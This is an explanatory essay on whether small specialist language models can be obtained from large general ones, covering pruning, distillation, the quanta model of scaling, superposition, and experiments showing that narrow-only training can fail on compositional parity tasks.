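# Can small specialised models be obtained from large general ones without losing the capabilities that matter?

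## The question and the basic terms

Many programmers use a coding assistant that runs on a large language model. Such a model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Its developer sets those numbers by training it to predict text from nearly every field that people write about, so the network that completes a Python function can also date the Punic Wars and explain how to thicken a sauce. A programmer rarely needs either ability, but the machine that runs the assistant has to store the numbers behind all of them. A natural goal is a much smaller model that keeps the coding ability and drops the rest.

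Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the strongest systems in any single domain are general ones. A developer who wants a model for one domain therefore typically fine-tunes a general model, training it further on material from that domain. Fine-tuning changes the values of the model's parameters but not how many there are, so the tuned model costs as much to run as the original. Michaud and colleagues also want narrower systems for safety. A network without broad knowledge may have fewer dangerous abilities, such as helping with chemical or biological weapons, and may be easier for researchers to understand and verify.

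A *general model* is a large network, trained on broad data, that is competent in many domains. A *specialist* is a smaller network that should do one task, such as coding, as well as the general model does. Building a small network is easy, and the general model already does the task well, so the difficulty is getting the same performance from a smaller network.

### What a language model consists of

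The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, or weights. Nearly all current language models arrange them in a design called the transformer, which works on tokens (words or fragments of words). For each token, the network keeps a running list of numbers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The list may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of its starting values and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

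The layers alternate between two types. An attention layer consists of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's stream to another's. In a Python file, a head might carry the name of a variable from the line that defines it to a later line that needs it. An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") consists of neurons, which work on one token's stream at a time. In the simplest version, a neuron with in-weights *w*, bias *b* and out-weights *v* takes the stream *x* and adds to it

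*v* · max(0, *w*·*x* + *b*).

The neuron adds nothing to the stream when the sum *w*·*x* + *b* is negative. When the sum is positive, it pushes the stream in the fixed direction *v*, and the push grows with the sum. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, according to Elhage and colleagues. For a stream of 2,048 entries, that is 8,192 neurons with 4,097 parameters each, or about 34 million parameters per layer.

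Neurons, heads and whole layers are all *components*, units that an engineer can delete. Deleting a neuron means removing its *w*, *b* and *v*. Researchers disagree about whether this also removes one identifiable piece of knowledge. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic, and he thinks that most neurons in current models have one main job. If he is right, an engineer might get some way towards a coding specialist by deleting neurons whose main jobs are unrelated to coding. According to the rival account, superposition, networks represent more features than they have neurons, so deleting one neuron damages several unrelated abilities.

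### Measuring performance and cost

Loss is the usual measure of how well a model predicts. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, measured in nats. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 100% gives a loss of zero. Llama-3.2-1B, a model from Meta with about a billion parameters, averages roughly 1.3 nats per token on the Python files that Michaud and colleagues used. It would have the same loss if it gave the right token a probability of 27% every time. Some researchers prefer to quote perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss, or about 3.7 here. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should adopt perplexity as a common measure for their models.

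Loss compares a model with the text. KL divergence compares one model with another. If the general model gives each possible next token *t* the probability *P*(*t*) and the specialist gives it *Q*(*t*), the divergence is

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*t*) ln [*P*(*t*) / *Q*(*t*)],

with the sum running over all tokens. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Suppose that at some point in a program the general model gives 90% to a closing bracket and 10% to a comma, while the specialist gives 60% and 40%. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23 nats. Both models would pick the bracket, so a test that checks only the top choice would find no difference between them. Averaged over many inputs, KL divergence is a strict standard of imitation, because it also counts disagreements that never change the answer.

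Running a model requires both memory and compute. The machine must hold every parameter in memory, however many tokens the user requests. At two bytes each, 8 billion parameters fill 16 gigabytes. Compute per token is the arithmetic needed to produce each token, roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter used. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token, so removing parameters reduces memory and compute together. In a *mixture-of-experts model*, layers contain many parallel blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router activates only a few of them for each token. If such a model has 100 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active at a time, it must hold all 100 billion in memory but needs only about as much compute per token as a dense model with 10 billion. Removing half its experts would greatly reduce the memory needed but hardly change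 the compute per token, provided the router still activated as many experts for each token as before.

### Which task, and which capabilities

The *narrow distribution* is the set of inputs that make up the target task, in the proportions in which they occur. For a model that specialises in translating English into German, it might be English sentences. Michaud and colleagues used Python documents from a public collection of GitHub code for their language models. In a smaller experiment on image recognition, they used the even digits from a standard set of handwritten digits.

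A good deal depends on where the boundary falls. Ten fixed prompts need only a table of ten replies, and a tiny specialist that handled them would prove nothing about large networks. "Everything a programmer might type to an assistant" takes in so much ordinary English and general knowledge that it is barely narrow at all. Nor does a task that looks unified to a person have to be unified inside the network. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) treats a task, informally, as a collection of prompts that a person could answer with a single algorithm. The language models in that study nonetheless used different circuits for different templates, that is, for different fixed patterns of prompt within one task. (A *circuit* is the connected set of components, or of directions in the weights, that carries out one piece of behaviour.)

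"The capabilities that matter" is even less precise. It can mean at least four things, and a specialised model may keep some of them while losing others.

Accuracy on typical inputs is the easiest to measure. For a specialised coding model, the measure could be the loss on ordinary Python files or the share of its programs that pass their tests. Michaud and colleagues measured only their language models' loss on Python documents.

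Calibration is a separate property. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence turn out right. The bracket-and-comma example shows how a specialist can match the general model's choices and still assign quite different probabilities. This matters when software uses the model's confidence, for instance to decide whether to pass a hard request to a person or a larger model. A low KL divergence from the general model preserves good calibration only if the general model was well calibrated, because a specialist that closely copies an overconfident model will also be overconfident.

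The task also includes unusual inputs, such as a Python file that calls an obscure library or has comments in Finnish. Poor performance on these inputs barely changes the average loss. If one token in a hundred comes from such a file and the specialist's loss there rises by one nat, its average loss goes from 1.30 to 1.31. Work on circuits gives some reason to expect this problem. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) isolated circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. When the researchers changed both the openings of the test sentences and the expected completions, the circuits often failed, even where the full models still worked.

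Finally, a task sometimes requires general abilities that its typical inputs barely use. A programmer may ask for a recipe site that converts cups of flour into grams, or for a function that handles Roman dates. The model then needs knowledge of cookery or ancient history that seems irrelevant to programming. It may also need to follow a long specification in plain English or work out why a customer's complaint implies a bug. These needs are hard to predict from a list of Python files, so a specialist model can seem complete when tested on its narrow distribution and still disappoint the people who use it.

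### Five routes to a specialist

An engineer can train a small network from scratch on the narrow distribution alone. *Pruning* deletes the components of the general model that contribute least to the task, usually followed by a short period of *recovery training* to restore lost performance. If the general model is a mixture of experts, the engineer can remove the experts that are seldom used for the task. *Distillation* trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the general model's output probabilities, commonly by minimising the KL divergence between the two models' output distributions. The most ambitious route, isolating the mechanism, means finding the circuit or weight directions that the general model uses for the task and keeping only those.

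Distillation and training from scratch require only that some small network can do the task and that training can find it. Pruning, expert removal and isolation also require that the parts of the general model needed for the task can be separated from the rest. If only the first condition held, a good small coding model could be trained, but nobody could cut one out of a large model.

### Many circuits or one algorithm

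Michaud and colleagues end their paper with two possible accounts of general ability. In the first, a general model can do many things because training has given it many different circuits, each for its own task. The hypothesis that a network's abilities divide into discrete pieces, or quanta, is one version of this account. If it is right, it should be possible in principle to move the circuits for one task into a smaller network and leave out the rest. In the second, intelligence comes from a single algorithm that the model applies to everything. The model would then have no separate part for a task such as coding that could be extracted, and a specialist as strong as the general model may be very hard to make.

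The pictures lead to different expectations about specialists. If a model is a stock of circuits, a specialist for a narrower task should be smaller. A model for Python alone should be smaller than one for all programming languages, and smaller still if it only has to complete single lines. Removing the circuits for recipes should not make the model worse at code. The specialist should still handle unusual inputs as long as the circuits for them were transferred, and if it fails on one, transferring the missing circuit should fix it.

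If there is one algorithm, narrowing the task should stop helping quite early. Below some size, every specialist would get worse, whatever its subject, especially on problems that require reasoning rather than routine. Specialists for law and for Python would need mostly the same core. A small model should also do well on typical inputs, where familiar patterns suffice, but fall behind on unusual ones, so a test of average accuracy might not reveal the difference between the pictures.

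This second set of predictions assumes that the unified algorithm takes up much of the network, because only then would it be an obstacle to small specialists. If it occupied a tenth of the parameters, and facts about Rome, sauces and everything else filled the rest, an engineer could build a far smaller model from the algorithm and the facts about Python. So part of the disagreement is about how much of a general model all its tasks share and how much is specific to each.

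Whether tasks appear to share circuits depends on the size of the components examined. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) found that circuits made up of whole components, such as attention heads, overlap even between unrelated tasks like addition and the reasoning benchmark ARC, while circuits made up of individual neurons were specific to their task. A head used in every task may be part of a common algorithm or may only do routine processing that all text requires, and overlap alone doesn't show which. Pachocki describes the many abilities of modern AI as coming from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data, but that process could produce either one shared algorithm or many separate circuits.

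The hope for small specialists rests on an assumption that can be called *local simplicity*: a network's computation on any one task or input is much simpler than its computation over all inputs. Michaud and colleagues state it as a hope, and the forms they list for the simpler computation include a circuit that people can interpret, a short program and a much smaller network. If the assumption holds, a company that needs only one task could stop paying to store and run the machinery for all the others; otherwise, a cheaper model will also be a weaker one. Interpretability, the effort to work out how networks produce their outputs, also depends on local simplicity. Nobody can take in billions of parameters at once, so researchers try to explain a model one behaviour at a time. This saves effort only if each behaviour uses a small part of the network. Otherwise an account of how the model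 completes a single line of Python would be nearly as long as an account of the entire network. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has since shifted substantially towards nearer-term safety work.

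## Why one task might need only a small part of a large network

If a large network's knowledge came in many separate pieces, most of them irrelevant to any one task, then each task would need only a small part of the network. The quanta model is a precise version of this idea, although its original purpose was to explain why language models improve so predictably as they get larger.

### The quanta model

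As language models get bigger, their average loss falls roughly as a power of their size. Each tenfold increase in parameters removes about the same fraction of the reducible loss, which is the loss above the minimum set by the unpredictability of text. Individual abilities improve less smoothly, and some appear quite suddenly at a particular size. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed one explanation for both facts.

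"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" supposes that predicting text breaks down into indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta. A quantum might be a single fact or the ability to continue a numbered list, and a network either has it or lacks it. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. The paper also assumes that how often each quantum is needed follows a power law, much as word frequencies do.

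The scaling law follows in a few steps. Rank the quanta from most to least used, and let *p*ₖ be the share of tokens on which the *k*-th one helps:

*p*ₖ = *A* / *k*^(α+1).

Here α is a positive number that sets how fast the frequencies fall, and *A* is whatever constant makes the shares add up to one. Assume that each token depends on exactly one quantum, and that the loss on it is *b* nats before the network learns that quantum and *a* nats afterwards. A network with the first *n* quanta still pays the extra *b* − *a* on every token that needs a later one, so its average loss is

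*L*(*n*) = *a* + (*b* − *a*) · (*p*ₙ₊₁ + *p*ₙ₊₂ + …).

For large *n* the sum in brackets is close to an integral, which comes to *A* / (α*n*^α). The floor *L*∞ is simply *a*, and so

*L*(*n*) ≈ *L*∞ + *C* / *n*^α, with *C* = (*b* − *a*)*A*/α.

If α = 0.5, *A* is about 0.38, so the most common quantum helps on 38% of tokens and the hundredth on only 0.04%. If a missing quantum adds 5 nats of loss on each token that needs it, a network with 100 quanta has a loss about 0.38 nats above the floor. Halving that gap takes 400 quanta, and halving it again takes 1,600. Each halving takes four times as many quanta because those still to be learned are rarely needed.

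Michaud and colleagues relate quanta to network size by assuming that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters. The number of quanta then grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and the loss falls with the same exponent α. They measured α at about 0.083 for Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. With an exponent this small, halving the reducible loss takes roughly 4,200 times as many quanta, and nearly all of a large model would consist of knowledge that is rarely needed.

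That factor is very sensitive to the measured value of α. Doubling α to 0.166 would cut the factor from 4,200 to about 65. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that fits which leave out the floor can easily understate an exponent by more than half.

### A task that uses 1% of the quanta

Suppose that a general model with 100 billion parameters uses 1% of its quanta for Python. If the quanta are all the same size and work independently, a network of 1 billion parameters could hold all of those quanta and match the general model on Python.

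In this model, if the Python quanta are spread evenly through the ranking, the tenth sits near position 1,000 overall and the hundredth near position 10,000, and their frequencies follow the same power law as before. A Python specialist should then need only 1% as many parameters as a general model to reach any given loss on Python. An engineer could instead use all 100 billion parameters for Python and fit in a hundred times as many Python quanta. That would cut the reducible loss by 90% if α is 0.5, but by only about a third if α is 0.083. If the lower figure is roughly right, specialising is more useful for making a model smaller than for making it much better.

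Both calculations depend heavily on the assumption that quanta are independent. Michaud and colleagues concede that quanta may form a hierarchy, with some depending on others. A Python specialist would then also need the general abilities that its Python skills depend on, such as reading English. If a core common to all tasks takes up 10% of the parameters, and Python needs 1% of the rest, the specialist needs 10.9% of the original parameters, making it about nine times smaller than the original instead of a hundred times. A hierarchy may also make the skills harder to learn in isolation. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark later studied this problem using a task whose parts build on one another.

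### Looking for quanta

Nobody has a list of the true quanta of language, so Michaud and colleagues started with multitask sparse parity, an artificial dataset whose quanta they knew because they had built them in.

The parity of a group of bits is 0 if an even number of them are 1, and 1 otherwise. Each input in the dataset has 500 control bits and 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it selects the subtask. Control bit 7, for example, might call for the parity of the 4th, 17th and 60th task bits, which makes the other 97 irrelevant. Every control bit has its own group of three task bits, and the network has to learn each group from examples. Knowing two bits of a group doesn't help to guess its parity, so the network tends to learn a subtask either completely or not at all. The subtask frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. The most common subtask accounts for about a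 third of the examples, and the rarest for roughly one in 17,000.

The experiments used networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons and training sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. Average loss fell smoothly, in line with the predicted power laws. On each subtask, however, networks failed below a rough threshold of network size or data and succeeded above it. They learned the subtasks approximately in order of frequency. Varying network size gave noisier results than varying the amount of data, possibly because the random starting weights influence which subtasks a network learns. A smooth average curve can therefore be made up of hundreds of sudden improvements on individual subtasks, though these experiments don't show whether this happens in language.

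The results for language were less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the losses of several Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, on about 10 million tokens. They call a token monogenic if predicting it depends on one quantum, and polygenic if it depends on several. The loss on a monogenic token should drop at one model size. They found such tokens, but on most tokens the loss improved at several sizes.

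The researchers then used gradients to look for quanta inside the smallest model, Pythia-70m. The gradient of the loss on a token shows how much a small change in each parameter would change that loss. Two tokens with similar gradients probably depend on the same parts of the network. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats and sorted them into 400 clusters by gradient similarity. Many clusters made sense. One contained various numbers that each continued a sequence. Most clusters contained a single repeated token, usually one that the model could predict for the same reason each time.

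If the clusters are quanta, their sizes should follow the power law too. Pythia's scaling implied a slope of −1.08, and the cluster sizes gave −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and produced similar-looking curves by simulating noisy clustering, so the agreement is rather weak evidence. The method also has little bearing on extraction. Similar gradients suggest that some tokens rely on the same mechanism, but finding out whether that mechanism works alone requires testing it with the rest of the network removed.

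### Other explanations of scaling

The hypothesis is difficult to refute because hardly any loss curve could contradict it. A token counts as monogenic if its loss drops suddenly and as polygenic if its loss declines gradually. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they allow that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also note that a sudden drop could be noise, since they had only one training run at each size.

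Two papers from 2026 weaken the case further by getting power laws without quanta. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 connections. At each step the walk moves to any neighbouring node with equal probability, so neither the graph nor the walks contain a power law. The loss still followed a power law, both as the networks grew and as the training data grew, and a power law fitted much better than an exponential. This is hard to explain with the quanta model, because if each connection is a quantum, the walks use all of them about equally often, and the loss should fall in a straight line as the network learns them one by one.

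In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) explain how loss falls with the amount of training text. In their account, the relation between tokens *n* places apart weakens as 1/*n*^β. Random noise in a sample of *P* tokens is about 1/√*P* in size, and a model can learn to use a relation only if it is stronger than this noise. The usable distance therefore grows as *P*^(1/(2β)). If β were 1, four times as much text would let the model look twice as far back. Looking further back makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining uncertainty falls as 1/*n*^γ. Reducible loss should therefore fall as 1/*P*^(γ/(2β)).

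Cagnetta and colleagues measured β and γ for a collection of children's stories and a set of Wikipedia articles. Without fitting any free parameters, they predicted exponents that closely matched those of transformers they trained from scratch on the same texts.

None of this proves that language models lack quanta. Cagnetta and colleagues list proofs that the quanta account is correct in special cases, such as multitask sparse parity, and their own theory concerns the amount of data and does not address how abilities are arranged in the weights. But a power law in the loss is now only weak evidence for quanta. This matters less for small specialists than it may seem, because they require only that a task depend on few of the network's parts. That could be true whatever the skills' frequencies are, and even if every skill improves gradually.

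### Superposition

Even if Python needs only 1% of what the general model has learned, finding the neurons that hold that 1% and deleting the rest works only if those neurons are separate from the ones used for everything else. Superposition is a reason to think they aren't separate.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature, such as "this text is inside a Python comment", as a direction in the space of neuron outputs. When the feature is present, the network's activity moves in that direction. A layer of *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network that uses these extra directions can represent more features than it has neurons, though the features interfere with each other somewhat.

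For example, five features can share two neurons, with their directions spaced 72 degrees apart like the spokes of a wheel. The next layer measures how far the activity extends along each spoke. If one feature is active at strength 1, the reading is 1 on its own spoke, 0.31 on the two neighbouring spokes and −0.81 on the far two. Adding a bias of −0.31 and then setting negative values to zero removes all the false readings and leaves 0.69 on the correct spoke. But if two features that are two spokes apart are both active at strength 1, the initial reading is 0.62 on the spoke between them and only 0.19 on each of their own. After the same bias and cut-off, the network detects the absent feature between them and misses the two that are present.

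Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that few are on at the same time. Elhage and colleagues saw this when they trained small networks to compress and then restore a list of artificial features. When the features were usually on, a network kept only the most important ones, one per dimension. As the features became rarer, the network stored more and more of them in directions that were not at right angles to each other. They suggest that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger and sparser ones, but add that it is very unclear what carries over from their toy models.

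### Packing circuits into a network

Storing features is easier than computing with them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that must compute, for every pair of features, whether both are present. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, and the simple solution gives each pair its own neuron. In a smaller design, each neuron is connected to a random handful of features and fires when at least two of them are present. To check a particular pair, the next layer averages all the neurons connected to both features. Some of those neurons may have fired because of other features, but when few features are present at once, most haven't, so the average is close to the correct answer. The number of neurons needed then grows more slowly than the number of features.

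The same averaging can fit *T* small circuits, each *d* neurons wide, into a large network *D* neurons wide, even when the network is too narrow to give every circuit its own neurons. Each circuit neuron has copies on several neurons of the large network, arranged so that the copies of neurons from two different circuits never overlap in more than one place. The network can then recover a circuit neuron's value by averaging its copies.

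Errors arise because the circuits share neurons. Activity from the circuits in use spills into idle ones, and at the next layer it returns to the circuits in use as noise. The cut-off at zero blocks most of it, since a neuron that serves only idle circuits stays off unless the stray input exceeds its threshold. If *z* circuits are in use at a time, the typical noise from the second layer on, relative to the signal, is around

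√(*zTd*² / *D*²),

and it grows slowly with depth. A layer of one circuit has about *d*² weights, so *Td*² is the number of weights per layer in all the circuits together, and *D*² is the number in the large network. What limits the packing is the circuits' total parameter count. Their neuron count doesn't appear in the formula at all. A thousand circuits of width 10 have as many neurons as a hundred circuits of width 100, but only a tenth of the weights, and they take up only a tenth of the room.

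As an example, let the large network be 100,000 neurons wide and the circuits 10 wide, with 10 in use at a time. Without sharing, the network has room for 10,000 circuits. With sharing it could hold 100,000, and the typical noise would be about a tenth of the signal. (The worst errors over all inputs would be considerably larger, so a network that had to be right every time would hold fewer.)

Suppose that one task needs 1,000 of those 100,000 circuits, or 1%, and that each circuit neuron has 20 copies. The 1,000 circuits then occupy 200,000 places on 100,000 neurons. If the places are spread at random, only about 14% of the neurons play no part in the task. An engineer could delete those neurons without harm, but deleting more would start to damage circuits that the task needs. If the engineer instead moved the 1,000 circuits to a new network where each had its own neurons, that network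 would need just 10,000 neurons.

### How small can the specialist be?

That example depends on one particular design. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves limits that apply to any design. For a class of tasks that includes the pairwise checks above, computing *m* features takes at least on the order of *m* log *m* parameters and √(*m* log *m*) neurons.

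The core of the proof is a counting argument, which is easiest to see in a task where the network must output its *m* input features in a prescribed new order. There are *m*! possible orders, and each requires different parameter values, so storing the parameters takes at least log₂(*m*!) bits. This grows like *m* log *m* and is about 8,500 bits for 1,000 features. The limit on neurons follows because a layer that connects *n* neurons to *n* others has *n*² weights. A more careful version of the argument allows the network to be wrong on a fixed, small enough share of inputs.

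Adler and Shavit also designed networks that come close to these limits. These networks compute *m* pairwise checks without error, using on the order of √*m* · log *m* neurons, whereas storing features can take as few as log *m* neurons. Researchers may therefore be able to detect far more features in a layer than the layer can compute.

Adler and Shavit read their result as a limit on distillation and other forms of compression, since no method can shrink a model below the minimum size if it has to keep all its features. The result is more encouraging for a specialised model, which has fewer features to keep and so a lower minimum. If a general model computes a billion features and the task needs 10 million of them, or 1%, the minimum number of parameters falls to 0.8% of the original minimum and the minimum number of neurons to 9%.

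Deleting 90% of the neurons in the 34-million-parameter MLP layer described earlier leaves 3.4 million parameters, or 10%, because the stream keeps its full width. To get down to 1%, the engineer must also make the stream ten times narrower, and every surviving neuron then needs new weights that fit the narrower stream. At that point the engineer is repacking the task into a new network, as distillation does, rather than just deleting parts of the old one.

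Repacking should therefore work better than deleting neurons, and much better if the general model is tightly packed. But the limits are minimums, and a trained model may be well above them, with spare neurons that an engineer can remove without loss. Recovery training after pruning can also do some repacking.

The 10% figure is less certain than the 1% figure. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares the two main designs for computing in superposition. In Adler and Shavit's design, the number of features grows almost as the square of the width, because the network cleans up the noise after each stage. In Hänni and colleagues' design, it grows only as the width to the power 1.5. If real models scale like the second design, a task with 1% of the features needs about 5% of the neurons.

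### Do real networks work like this?

All these results concern idealised logical tasks in which features are either on or off and very few are on together. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that the resources their design needs grow exponentially with the number of active features. Ten active features multiply them by about 10,000, so the design is not practical for a language model.

Their lower limit is more reliable because it comes from a counting argument that assumes nothing about the network's structure. It does assume that the features could have been combined in any way. The features of language surely have regularities, and a network that exploited them could work with fewer parameters than the formula requires. That would affect both general and specialised models, and it isn't obvious which would benefit more. A general model has more regularities to exploit across subjects, so 1%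 of the features might need more than 1% of the parameters.

Experiments have been slow to confirm that training produces computation in superposition. One toy network from 2025 seemed to do it, computing 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. Its loss was lower than 0.083, the loss it would have had if it had computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to a quirk of the set-up, which mixed a little of every input into the targets for the others. The network had learned to reproduce the mixing, and its advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing from the targets.

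*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) later reported a different outcome for a version of the same toy network, trained with a loss that used the fourth power of each error instead of the square. Under squared error, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of 0.5. Under the fourth power, it adds four times as much, which favours sharing neurons among all the functions over ignoring half of them. The researchers checked their account of the result by replacing the learned weights with a hand-designed code of the same form, which gave a loss only 1.1 to 1.2 times as high.

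Networks that share neurons may do so in ways theorists didn't anticipate. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network of 1,000 neurons on the pairwise task, using 100 inputs with three on at a time. Each neuron in Hänni and colleagues' main design responds to only a few inputs, but every neuron in the trained network responded to all 100, with a weight of roughly 0.1 for about three quarters of them and −0.25 for the others. For any pair of inputs, adding the outputs of the neurons that have the same weight for both and subtracting the outputs of the rest gives approximately the right answer, and the same neurons serve all 4,950 pairs. The network kept this arrangement even when it had enough neurons for each pair to have its own.

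This makes it harder to extract a specialised model than it would be with the theoretical design. An engineer who wanted to keep only 50 of the 4,950 pairs would find no neurons to delete. Newgas draws a similar lesson for interpretability, where researchers often look for a circuit as a sparse subset of a network's connections.

But his network had only one layer of computation, and the noise that limits the packing of circuits starts to build up at the second. Keeping circuits on separate neurons where possible is therefore more useful in a deeper network. His training also penalised large weights, which favours spreading each computation widely. Some trained networks do resemble the theory. Adler and Shavit report that one of their techniques, which routes the inputs for each output into a separate channel, was later found in small networks trained in the ordinary way. According to the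 survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the solutions that small networks find depend on their architecture and loss.

Evidence from large models is even harder to interpret. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that a layer with far fewer neurons than features is consistent with several mechanisms, so counting the two doesn't show that the layer computes in superposition. The paper also warns that a layer computing an enormous number of logical functions can get fewer than one in 10²¹ of them wrong on average and still get at least one wrong on most inputs. A specialised model that packs its circuits tightly could likewise have an excellent average loss but make an error somewhere in nearly every long program.

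## Why training on the narrow task alone can fail

If coding takes only a small network, a developer could train one on Python files from the start. The network would never learn Roman history, so the developer wouldn't have to separate that knowledge from its coding skills. This should work if the quanta described in the previous section were independent, since Python files would exercise every skill that a Python specialist uses. But if hard skills build on easier ones, the narrow data may leave out the easier ones, and training can fail. In their 2025 work on narrow AI, Michaud and colleagues designed an artificial task on which training on the narrow data alone fails completely.

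### A parity task with building blocks

The task, compositional multitask sparse parity, extends the parity dataset from the quanta experiments. As before, each control bit selects a subtask, and the answer is the parity of that subtask's group of task bits. But the groups no longer overlap, and several control bits can be on at once, in which case the answer is the parity of all the task bits in the selected groups. A sample is *atomic* if one control bit is on and *composite* if several are.

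A small version might have three control bits and nine task bits. Let the first group be task bits 2, 5 and 9, the second 1, 4 and 6, and the third 3, 7 and 8. If the task bits are 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 1, the correct answers are:

| Control bits | Type | Task bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | atomic | 2, 5, 9 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | atomic | 1, 4, 6 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | atomic | 3, 7, 8 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | composite | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 | 1 |
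| 1 1 1 | composite | all nine | 0 |

The answer to a composite sample is the parity of the atomic answers. The three atomic answers here are 1, 0 and 1, with two ones, so the last row is 0. A network that can already do the atomic subtasks only has to learn this short final step.

The main experiment used 64 task bits and four subtasks of four bits each, so the composition of all four depended on 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks, each from a different random seed, on an equal mixture of the four subtasks and the composition, and another 40 on the composition alone. All had two hidden layers of 128 neurons. Within 2 billion samples, 27 of the 40 networks trained on the mixture had learned the composition, typically in the first 200 million, but none of those trained on the composition alone had.

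Only a fifth of the samples in the mixture were composite, so a typical successful network had trained on about 40 million of them. Networks trained without atomic samples still failed after 2 billion composite samples.

Depth helped too. With a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, 19 of 40 networks learned the composition from the mixture. With 361 neurons in that layer, which roughly matches the two-layer network's parameter count, 16 did. These gaps are modest for 40 runs, but the two-layer networks were also much faster. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer computes the atomic parities and the second combines them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the atomic samples also helped networks with only one hidden layer. Perhaps they helped by showing which 16 bits matter.

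### Why the easy subtasks help

A network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits still does no better than chance, just as two bits out of three were no help in the quanta experiments. Training adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, and here hardly any direction lowers it until the network has nearly the whole solution.

There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 bits out of 64, but about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 16. The atomic subtasks replace the search for 16 bits with four searches for 4 bits each, which have about 2.5 million candidates in total. The network then has to learn the parity of four values that it already computes.

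The counts are only a guide, because training doesn't test the candidates one at a time. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that ordinary networks need at least on the order of *d*^(*k*−1) training steps to learn a parity of *k* bits out of *d*. With 64 bits, ignoring constant factors, that is about 260,000 steps for a 4-bit parity and 10²⁷ for a 16-bit one. The networks trained on the composition alone had a million steps.

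Training failed even though the data contained enough information to solve the task. Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, could find the 16 bits from little more than 64 random samples. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, note that gradient training can learn any parity if the network's architecture and starting weights are contrived to make it carry out this procedure.

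The failures weren't due to a lack of neurons either. The networks that failed had 256, and a single layer of 16 can compute the parity of 16 bits. Each of the 16 neurons adds up the bits, and their thresholds run from 0 to 15. If the first neuron has an output weight of 1 and the rest alternate between −2 and 2, the total is 0 when the sum is even and 1 when it is odd. So a network may need broad training to learn a skill that takes very few neurons to perform.

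### Do language skills build on one another?

Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad body of text. The composition-only dataset is also much harder to learn from than most narrow datasets, because it leaves out every easy example. A collection of Python files has one-line assignments as well as compilers, so it already includes many of the simpler examples a model needs to learn the harder ones. But it may lack material from outside programming that would also help.

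Language models seem to learn simple skills before combinations of them. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested training checkpoints of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. One composite task, turning "run" into "RUNNING", combines adding "-ing" with capitalising. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in 3 before both. The order was similar across models, even between one trained mainly on natural language and another trained on much more code.

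This is weaker evidence for a hierarchy than it looks, because a combination is usually harder than its parts and would tend to come later even if the model learned it independently. The 22 exceptions also suggest that models can sometimes do without a component, at least at the accuracy that Liu and colleagues required. They did not train a model without the component skills, whereas the parity experiment included one.

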